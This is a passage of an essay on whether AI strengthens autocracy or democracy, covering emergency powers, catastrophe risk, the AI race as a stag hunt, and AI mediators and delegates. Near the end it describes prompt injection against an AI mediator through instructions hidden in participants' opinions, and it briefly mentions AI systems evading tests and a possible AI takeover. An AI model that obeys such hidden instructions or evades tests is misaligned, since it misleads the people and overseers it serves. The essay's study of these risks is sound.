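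Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason China is stable. Their study also can't show that AI would turn a democracy into a dictatorship, because the officials who bought the software already worked for a dictatorship.

### Do autocrats gain more than their opponents?

Citizens can use AI too. Page describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. But in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) find that advances in AI and communications technology have held back democracy in many countries over the past ten years. They attribute this to governments' ability to combine the technology with administrative resources that civil society groups usually lack. For example, a ministry with a face-recognition program and a national photo register can identify everybody, while an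 activist with the same program can identify only a few officials. Many other things also weakened democracy in that decade, so this pattern across countries is less convincing evidence than the Chinese study.

AI might also make autocracies better at governing. Von Knebel argues that democracy spread partly because democracies outperformed their rivals. One study he cites found that countries became about 20 per cent richer per person after democratising. Soviet planners, by contrast, could never process enough information to run an economy well. An AI might be able to, and a dictator would then have one less reason to tolerate open debate.

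But repression can spoil the information that an AI needs, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. The more a government represses them, the less its AI can learn from what they write and do. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a paper that calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". If everyone praises the leader online, software trained on those posts can't distinguish loyal citizens from frightened ones. The problem limits AI that predicts opinions more than AI that recognises faces, which can identify a protester who has never posted anything online.

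*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI creates both problems and opportunities under every kind of government. That is a fair description of the present, but it is less reassuring about a future in which machines can replace soldiers and workers, because a dictator with such machines could badly misjudge public opinion and still stay in power.

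### How much governments still need workers

American workers receive a smaller share of the country's income than they did in the 1970s. On the power view, this is a warning because it may mean employers need workers less.

AI can't explain most of the fall in labour's share of income, which began decades ago. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, the political scientist Carles Boix describes inequality in the United States, Britain and Japan as high in the nineteenth century, much lower by the middle of the twentieth, and rising again since about 1970 or 1980. He thinks technology drove these shifts by changing which workers employers needed. Democracy survived in all three countries during the recent rise, so a falling labour share doesn't destroy it quickly.

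The share also measures what workers earn, not how much production they could stop. A few thousand dockers receive a tiny part of national income but can hold up much of a country's trade. The bargaining model depends on how much production would continue if workers stayed at home. In every large economy, very little would continue now, so voters still have the leverage that Garfinkel worries they will lose.

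### Institutions that outlast their causes

Pensioners show that people can have political power without working. They don't staff factories or fight wars, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Perhaps a whole population could hold power this way, but today's pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and could strike on their behalf. If nobody worked, the vote would have to protect everyone without that support.

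Democracies don't usually collapse as soon as conditions turn against them. Diamond (2020) divides the years since 1976 into four periods of eleven years. The share of democracies that failed was 14 per cent in the first period, under 11 per cent in the next two, and 18 per cent from 2009 to 2019. At that last rate, and with no new democracies, half would be gone in about 38 years. Habit and institutions might therefore sustain democracy through decades of automation, but these figures give no reason to expect it to last for Garfinkel's thousand years. Von Knebel adds that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid an eventual breakdown.

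A country's need for workers and soldiers has not reliably protected its democracy. Every industrial country needed both in the two decades after 1922. In that period, dictators and occupying armies took over nearly two thirds of the world's democracies, according to the *Journal of Democracy*'s *Debate: Why Democracies Survive*. Germany's experience still partly supports the view that power decides what follows. A general strike helped defeat an attempted coup in Berlin in 1920. By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about six million Germans were unemployed, and the unions did not call another general strike.

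Organisation matters as well as need. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites research that explains why the Arab Spring led to democracy in Tunisia but not in Egypt, where earlier governments had repressed and co-opted independent groups. One of Tunisia's most important groups was its trade union federation, so even this example depended partly on workers. Rivalries among the powerful can also help democracy. According to *How did we get to democracy*, France's Third Republic survived after 1870 largely because its opponents couldn't agree on what should replace it.

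Constitutional design matters as well as power. By 1933 German workers had lost much of their leverage, but the constitution also gave the president emergency powers that made it easier for Hitler to establish a dictatorship. A better constitution might have given his opponents more time, though it could hardly have saved a democracy that so few powerful people were willing to defend.

### Democracy before industry

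Industrial workers can't be the whole explanation for democracy, because some democracies existed long before factories. India also adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most Indians were farmers. Garfinkel concedes that industrialisation can't explain why India is a democracy and China isn't.

The political scientist David Stasavage explains the earliest cases differently. According to a 2022 summary of his book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, early democracy tended to flourish where rulers didn't know what people were growing and had few ways to find out. Rulers lost revenue if they underestimated production and provoked resistance if they overestimated it. Medieval European kings had to ask for consent because they had no tax bureaucracy, while Chinese emperors had one and didn't need consent.

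If Stasavage is right, democracy does not depend on factories, but AI looks more dangerous. A tax office with AI could learn what every household earns and spends without having to ask. On his account, a ruler could then govern without people's consent even while they still had jobs. However, his theory concerns how early democracies arose, and modern ones have survived even though governments have collected income tax returns for a century. What a government knows about its citizens seems to matter less once they have the vote and know how to use it.

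### Owning the machines

If people can no longer bargain with their labour, they might bargain with capital. Sam Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax, and every adult would receive a yearly distribution. Citizens would share in the profits from AI whether or not they had jobs.

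Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale, paying residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court allowed it. At the next election, voters chose a candidate who promised much larger dividends. Alaskans used their votes to defend the dividend, so the case gives little reason to think that such payments could protect the vote itself. Kulveit and colleagues raise this difficulty about redistribution.

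Shares that people own outright would be safer than a payment the legislature sets each year, though owners would still depend on courts to enforce their rights. Workers can refuse to work without a court's help, but the machines would keep running even if a dictator cancelled ten million people's shares by decree.

Ownership could replace labour as leverage only if it let people withhold something the government needs. Suppose cities and cooperatives owned most of a country's data centres and the government had to rent computing power from them. If a president cancelled an election, they could refuse to supply computing power, much as workers can now strike. The president might send soldiers to seize the data centres, and human soldiers might refuse to go. If the soldiers were machines, the cities would also need some control over the orders the machines received.

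## Does preventing catastrophe require concentrated power?

If cities, courts and a parliament each controlled some of a country's AI systems, a president would find it harder to cancel an election, but the government might also find it harder to stop someone from releasing a pathogen. Bostrom thinks the world could survive some inventions only with constant surveillance and an authority above national governments, and Mittiga thinks a severe enough climate crisis could justify overriding the voters. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, instead thinks that concentrated power creates catastrophic risk and that wider democracy would reduce it.

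### Kemp's case

The "stomp reflex" is Kemp's name for governments' habit of seizing powers in a crisis and keeping them. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), CSER's notice of his BBC essay, summarises his warning that politicians had sought more power in past crises and were doing so again.

Kemp's broader argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) concerns "Goliaths", societies in which one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. Wismayer's profile of him, *Humanity's Endgame*, describes Kemp's dataset of about 300 states over five thousand years. In it, a state's risk of ending rose for roughly its first 200 years and then stayed high.

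Kemp argues that Goliaths grow where resources such as grain are easy to seize and store, a few people can monopolise the weapons, and the rest can't easily leave. Wealth then concentrates, and the rich compete for status and capture the state. When a drought, plague or invasion comes, rulers who care most about keeping power handle it badly, and the public has little reason to help them. Çatalhöyük, an early town in what is now Turkey, stayed highly egalitarian for about a thousand years. By one estimate its inequality then doubled within three centuries, and people abandoned it a few centuries later.

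Modern Goliaths can destroy much more than themselves. Kemp points to nuclear arsenals, where each country's weapons give its rivals a reason to build more. Soviet history also supports his case. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992.

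The historical pattern is harder to interpret than these cases. Suppose inequality rose in 90 of 100 states during the century before they collapsed. Rising inequality would be a useful warning sign if it occurred in only 40 of 100 states that survived a similar century, but not if it occurred in 90 of them. Nearly all large states have been unequal, including some that lasted a long time.

Kemp also argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off. He told Wismayer that extreme poverty in Somalia fell by 20 per cent in the decade after its government collapsed in 1991. But Somalia had neighbours to trade with and no nuclear weapons, and Kemp expects a global collapse to be far worse.

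To show how democracy could reduce the danger, Kemp imagines a "Trinity jury" of 100 randomly chosen Americans deciding whether to test the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Germany had already surrendered, and physicists had considered a remote possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Kemp thinks the jury would almost certainly have said no. But in a Gallup poll that August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of using atomic bombs on Japanese cities. They already knew the bomb had worked, and no physicist had briefed them, so a jury might have decided differently. Even a refusal wouldn't have stopped the Soviet bomb project, which had begun two years earlier.

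Kemp would also cap personal wealth at $10 million and make companies and states pay for the damage they cause. Wismayer told him the list was starting to sound like a fever dream. The Irish Times review of *Goliath's Curse* finds Kemp better at diagnosis than at prescribing solutions, and calls his conclusion "far too vague". His main example of a better process is the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion. The assembly considered a question that had divided the country for decades, and it did not need to act quickly or find anyone in hiding.

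His remedy is best suited to risks that powerful organisations choose to take. According to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, he suggested in April 2026 that citizen juries, briefed by experts, should have a say in existential decisions about technology that private companies now make alone. A jury could refuse to let a company train a dangerous model, but it couldn't find one person growing a virus in a rented room, the case that led Bostrom to policing.

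### How governments use emergency powers

About nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) tested whether these provisions save lives in natural disasters, using records from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 by how much power it gives a leader in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected and for national income, population and type of government.

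More people died in disasters where the constitution gave leaders more power. Each extra tenth of a point on an index of that power was associated with about 8 per cent more deaths, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that some leaders use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

One of their own results makes that explanation less certain. If leaders were neglecting rescue work to exploit emergency powers, the pattern should be stronger where they had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Still, they found no sign that the extra powers saved lives.

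Governments declare states of emergency unlawfully fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines 853 declarations and classes 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the constitution. Governments that needed a second chamber's approval were also more likely to break it than those that didn't, perhaps because a stricter rule is easier to break.

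A leader can also take sweeping powers lawfully. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how Hungary's parliament voted on 30 March 2020 to let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. The same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting about Covid-19. Parliament ended the state of emergency in June, but the government declared another in November.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the research, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 per cent. At that rate, if four in every hundred democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, seven would erode under an emergency. But the emergency may not have caused all of the increase. Lührmann and Rooney compare it to a fever,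 which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do it.

The pandemic allowed a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, count 99 governments, about half the world's total, that had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. They conclude that political incentives largely explain these decisions and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to approve the emergency. India imposed a strict national lockdown by decree, without declaring an emergency or involving parliament. Powers introduced without a formal declaration may become precedents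 for less serious crises, according to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law.

Governments do seek more power in a crisis, as Kemp says, but whether they keep it depends much more on the country. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, in the second quarter of 2021, compared with 48 a year earlier. Of the 44 states with major violations by July 2021, 30 were autocracies. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* notes that governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing a new date. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of research, cites a study that found a lower risk of democratic decline during the pandemic in countries with a stronger rule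 of law.

Courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken or withdraw emergency measures. This sometimes did harm, as when a few courts struck down quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus. One way to reduce such harm is to set the limits beforehand. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before any emergency to decide how far officials may go, and that assemblies could judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. Officials could then act within hours without asking permission, and would know what they would be held accountable for.

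### Covid-19, famine and climate

In official figures, autocracies seemed to handle Covid-19 better than democracies. Early studies based on those figures supported the "efficient autocracy" view that governments less constrained by individual rights can act more forcefully against a disease. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* describes this view and reasons to doubt it, including the low death tolls that Belarus reported after its leader had played down the virus.

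In *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, Neumayer and Plümper (2022) compared official Covid-19 death counts with excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal for the time of year. For example, if a country that usually has 40,000 deaths in a month records 50,000 and attributes 3,000 to Covid-19, its 10,000 excess deaths exceed the official Covid-19 count by 7,000. Overwhelmed hospitals or a shortage of tests may explain some of that gap without any falsification. They therefore allowed for infection and vaccination rates, age, income, the strictness of lockdowns and the effectiveness of each government.

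In the 93 countries with reliable data from March 2020 to December 2021, the number of deaths missing from the official count each month was 12.7 per 100,000 people higher in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic. In a country of 50 million, that would be 6,350 more missing deaths a month. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid-19 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, and Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths.

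When Neumayer and Plümper counted excess deaths, the autocratic advantage disappeared. Democracies did somewhat better, but the difference was only marginally significant, and it lost significance when the researchers added 65 countries whose total deaths the World Health Organization had partly estimated. Autocracies therefore had no general advantage, but the study is weak evidence that democracies had one. Individual countries also varied a great deal. China, New Zealand and Australia all kept their death rates very low in this period.

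The record favours democracy more clearly for earlier epidemics. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites an analysis by The Economist of all epidemics from 1960 to February 2020, in which democracies had lower death rates on average.

The best-known argument about democracy and disasters is the economist Amartya Sen's claim, in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports the first deaths, and a government that faces an election has a strong reason to send food. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed perhaps 30 million people, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and the government came to believe it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

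Sen's rule may have exceptions, such as the hunger in Malawi in 2002, depending on how one defines famine and democracy. It also applies only to disasters that make news. India's voters and newspapers could prevent a sudden famine but put up with slow malnutrition. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total.

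Climate change is slow too, and democracies' record on it is mixed. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. More democratic countries made stronger political commitments to limit climate change, but democracy's effect on emissions was unclear. China now builds more solar power and more coal power than any other country, so it can be cited as evidence both for and against concentrated power.

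### Threats that allow no second try

Democracy's advantage in a famine comes from feedback. Reporters find people dying, the public is outraged, and the government changes course while it can still save most of those at risk. Voters can also replace a government that handled one epidemic badly before the next one begins. This feedback comes too late if the first failure kills billions, so a good record against famine doesn't show that a democracy would prevent such a catastrophe.

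Average performance also matters less when a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of 200 countries independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a globally fatal release of a pathogen in a given decade. The chance that all of them succeed is about 82 per cent (0.999^200). The world would therefore face a risk of about 18 per cent each decade, even though every country would look excellent in a study that compared them.

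This supports Bostrom's argument that some protection has to work everywhere, but it doesn't show that a single authority should provide it. Such an authority would replace 200 separate chances of failure with one, but if it concealed its mistakes, as the Soviet authorities did at Sverdlovsk, no other government could correct them. Every statistic about disasters comes from a world that has survived, so nobody can compare how often democracies and autocracies cause human extinction.

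Some of the evidence still applies to threats that allow no second try, because even these usually give some warning, such as a laboratory accident or an AI system that evades a test. Governments that punish people for reporting bad news are less likely to learn of these warnings in time. That favours openness before the danger arrives, but it doesn't settle who should have the power to stop it.

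### The AI race as a stag hunt

The companies that build the most advanced AI have begun to say they are moving too fast. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to its systems as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

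Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, explain why this agreement doesn't end the race. The companies are competing within a larger contest between the United States and China. American companies and officials argue that China will win if they slow down, so the companies can use that contest as an excuse to keep racing.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter would prefer the stag and leaves only for fear that somebody else will leave first. Many people instead assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and that only a powerful authority could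 stop it.

Suppose two companies would each gain 10 by pacing their work together. A company that races gains 6 whatever the other does, and one that paces alone gains 0. If the other company will pace with probability *p*, pacing gains 10*p* on average, which is more than 6 when *p* is above 60 per cent. Enough assurance to raise *p* above that level would give both companies reason to pace without anyone forcing them.

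This gets harder with more companies. If a company needs five rivals to hold back, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 59 per cent (0.9^5). Racing is then slightly better than holding back, even though each rival is quite reliable.

Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on what a company could gain by racing while its rival held back. If it gained 12 instead of 6, it would race even if it fully trusted its rival, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. In this example, racing alone stops being attractive if it carries more than a one in six chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing, because 12 × 5/6 = 10, which is what each company gets when both hold back. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent would still race,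 even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

Coercion can solve a prisoner's dilemma between companies. A fine of 3 for racing would cut a company's gain from 12 to 9, less than the 10 it would get from pacing together. A national government can impose such a fine at home, but nobody can fine the United States or China. Landemore and Tang's proposal is therefore most useful in the contest between states, where the alternative would be a world authority like the one Bostrom describes.

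### A witness that rivals could believe

Landemore and Tang think assurance needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification by reporting whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds for their evaluations, so a rival company might doubt their reports, and a rival government almost certainly would.

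The witness would be a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Landemore sets out how to create one in stages in the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI systems would first consult very large numbers of people online and draft a set of principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and then a global assembly, which the United Nations could convene, would approve, amend or replace the text.

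Landemore concedes that no court could enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which has gained influence over decades as campaigners and states have cited it. Those who refused to join might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips. Such penalties would bring back some coercion, and the countries that supply the chips would have to impose them.

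The lack of enforcement is a weaker objection than it first appears, because hunters who trust one another don't need it. They do need accurate information. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is secretly racing, and inspectors then visit the rival and report nothing wrong. Suppose also that a rival that was pacing would always pass the inspection. If the inspectors would have caught a cheat more than a third of the time, the government should now be more than 60 per cent confident that its rival is pacing. At exactly one third, its confidence is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3), or 60 per cent.

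An assembly of ordinary people would be useful for setting the thresholds and making an honest report harder for governments to dismiss, though it wouldn't help inspectors find a hidden data centre. But American officials might suspect that its Chinese members couldn't contradict their government, and the assembly would then lose credibility with one of the two states it most needed to reassure. A standing technical inspectorate, with staff from both countries, might do the job better.

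Decades are also too long to wait if AI keeps improving quickly. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly but planned for it to deal with climate change first.

Countries could enter an agreement more easily if they stood to lose less when another country broke it. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes that an international network of laboratories develop safe AI that could defend against "rogue" AI with harmful goals. If such defences raised a country's payoff from pacing alone from 0 to 3, pacing would be worthwhile once the chance that the other country also paced exceeded 43 per cent (3/7), instead of 60 per cent. Spreading the work across several countries would also keep any one of them from controlling the defence, although dangerous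 research would be harder to keep secret in a network with many members.

### What Washington has done

In practice, a few governments and companies are making the decisions. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

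The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. Because they also choose and pay the auditors, the accord has the same weakness that Landemore and Tang see in the companies' own promises. It could still help American companies trust one another, because all six accept similar checks at the same time. It does nothing to reassure China. Trump said there that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Burnham's proposed international compact would need both governments' support.

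Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making these choices in private meetings, without political accountability, and that their financial and political incentives all favour going faster. She cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. American voters seem to want more restraint on AI than their leaders do. Although a poll isn't a considered judgement, this counts against the assumption that only a government that doesn't answer to voters would accept restraint.

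Congress could require AI developers to show restraint. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

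The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a stag hunt requires, because the evaluators would work for the public instead of the companies. It would give the state great power over a few firms without requiring it to watch everyone else. Congress could amend the law, and voters could replace the officials who used it. But a department that could stop any AI project might still favour the president's friends, so it would need protection from political orders as well as from industry.

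This approach works only if advanced AI continues to be built by a few companies with enormous data centres. If one person could build an equally dangerous system on ordinary hardware, governments would face the same choice about surveillance as with household nuclear bombs. The draft act might also come too late. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months.

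## Can citizens helped by AI decide well enough?

American voters may want more restraint on AI than their leaders do, but they would still have to work out which of three bills in Congress would provide it. Brennan thinks most voters judge such questions badly. An old mathematical argument gives reason to hope that a large group can judge well even if its members are mediocre, but it depends on conditions that AI could help meet or could undermine.

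### When a majority is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct one, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. When each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time in a group of 101 and over 99.9 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

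Independence is the condition most easily broken, because voters who rely on the same source share its mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 101 voters copy the answers of one AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, while the other 81 still judge for themselves. The average voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 58 per cent, but the majority's falls from 84 to about 73 per cent. When the AI is wrong, all 20 vote wrongly, and the other 81 seldom cast enough correct votes to outweigh them.

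An AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would improve the group's record even if everybody copied it. Voters would need a way to know it was that accurate, though, and they would all make its remaining mistakes together. The theorem also applies only where an option can be correct. Voters can be wrong about whether a speed limit will save lives, but how much delay a saved life is worth is a question of values.

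AI voting advice can help individuals and still skew the overall vote towards some parties. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. For a slim majority, the model recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. People with little education or interest in politics gained most. Just under 70 per cent of the recommendations matched those of a standard formula based on experts' placement of the parties. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza warn that it is extremely hard to trace where such biases come from. The recommendations also relied on only three issues,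 which is little to go on when choosing a party.

### Can a diverse group beat the experts?

Landemore's case for lottery-chosen legislatures depends on discussion as well as counting votes. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group whose members think in different ways can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals. One of her examples is the murder trial in the film *12 Angry Men*. A juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade, and an elderly juror remembers the marks that glasses had left on a witness's nose. Nobody selecting a panel of experts would have known to look for either juror.

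She draws on a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In it, simulated problem-solvers search for the highest point in a landscape. Each has its own rules about where to look next, and when one gets stuck, another takes over. A group of ten solvers picked at random did slightly better than a group of the ten that did best alone. The best ones used similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

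The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page built on this model assumes most of its conclusion. It assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, another in the pool can find an improvement. A large enough random group will include all of these solvers, whereas the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of a single one. The model also assumes that everyone agrees about which point is higher, but voters often disagree about that.

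Her criticism removes the mathematical support for the claim that diversity generally beats ability. It doesn't undermine the more modest claim that outsiders can point out blind spots that experts share. But the outsiders have to be heard. Jurors can hear each other out in an afternoon, but a country of fifty million needs some way to combine what people say.

### How an AI mediator works

An AI mediator drafts statements that a divided group might accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

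1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful statements.
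5. The members rank these themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques, and the members vote again. They finish by choosing between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. It uses rankings because adding up scores would reward people for exaggerating. Suppose four members give statement A 6 out of 10 and statement B 5, while a fifth gives A 0 and B 10. B wins on points, 30 to 24, but A wins on rankings because four of the five prefer it. However, the fifth member may sincerely feel that strongly, and rankings don't record that.

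The main test of the system, published in the journal *Science* in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, especially since the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The AI took seconds to produce a statement, while people took minutes. Tessler and colleagues also report that groups were less divided afterwards, and that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements.

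The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it gave minority views too much weight. Some people would welcome that as a protection for minorities, but voters might reasonably expect to choose such a rule themselves rather than discover it in the software afterwards.

Later work suggests that a statement everyone accepts may not be of much use. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement on a platform where AI delegates deliberate for their users. The platform's own voting method produced the statements that best represented the delegates' positions, but these averaged less than 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told to be specific scored over 3 but represented the delegates less well. AI systems did the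 scoring, so the exact figures mean little. But the trade-off is familiar from human committees, where naming a deadline or a tax rate gives somebody a reason to object.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains of an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys instead of deliberation. That complaint is fair to the Habermas Machine in one respect, since its participants never speak to one another. A juror who knew about switchblades could put the fact in an opinion, but nobody could ask a follow-up question. In Reber's own project, AI would translate, summarise and moderate while people argue.

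Dishonest participants could also manipulate an AI mediator by hiding an instruction in an opinion, telling it to favour one side or ignore the rest. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks using data from a British deliberation and found that their success depended on how evenly opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Filters and further training can make the AI more resistant. A human chair can also be biased or bribed, but participants usually can't control one by hiding instructions in their opinions.

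### Several statements instead of one

A few statements may describe a divided population's views better than one compromise. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for finding them that borrows from proportional elections. If five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who agree with one another are entitled to a statement that at least some of them support. A group of 60 with a common outlook would be entitled to about three.

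The method uses a language model to write a statement that some group of 20 would strongly support, and to predict from people's written opinions how much each person would agree with any statement. With 100 people, the simplest version picks the statement whose 20 strongest supporters like it most, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats this with the other 80 until everybody has a statement. In a test on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the resulting five statements.

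*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, explains that the original guarantee of fair representation assumes the model answers perfectly. If the model wrongly predicts what farmers would accept, they may lose their statement without knowing they were entitled to one. The method could give a parliament or a citizens' assembly an accurate picture of public opinion, which is more than an election provides, but somebody would still have to choose among the five statements.

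### AI delegates

An AI delegate takes part in decisions while the person it represents does something else. This would answer Bobbio's objection that a good citizen would have to vote every day, provided the delegate votes as the citizen would.

Gudiño-Rosero tested this with choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main presidential candidates in 2022. Six language models learned from half of the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. They were right about 69 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their predictions were usually more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own side's proposals.

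These models are several generations old and knew very little about each person. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for shareholders, cites research that found models were more accurate and less biased when they had more personal information. But even a delegate that was right 95% of the time would cast 50 wrong votes in every thousand, and Schneier imagined thousands of votes a day.

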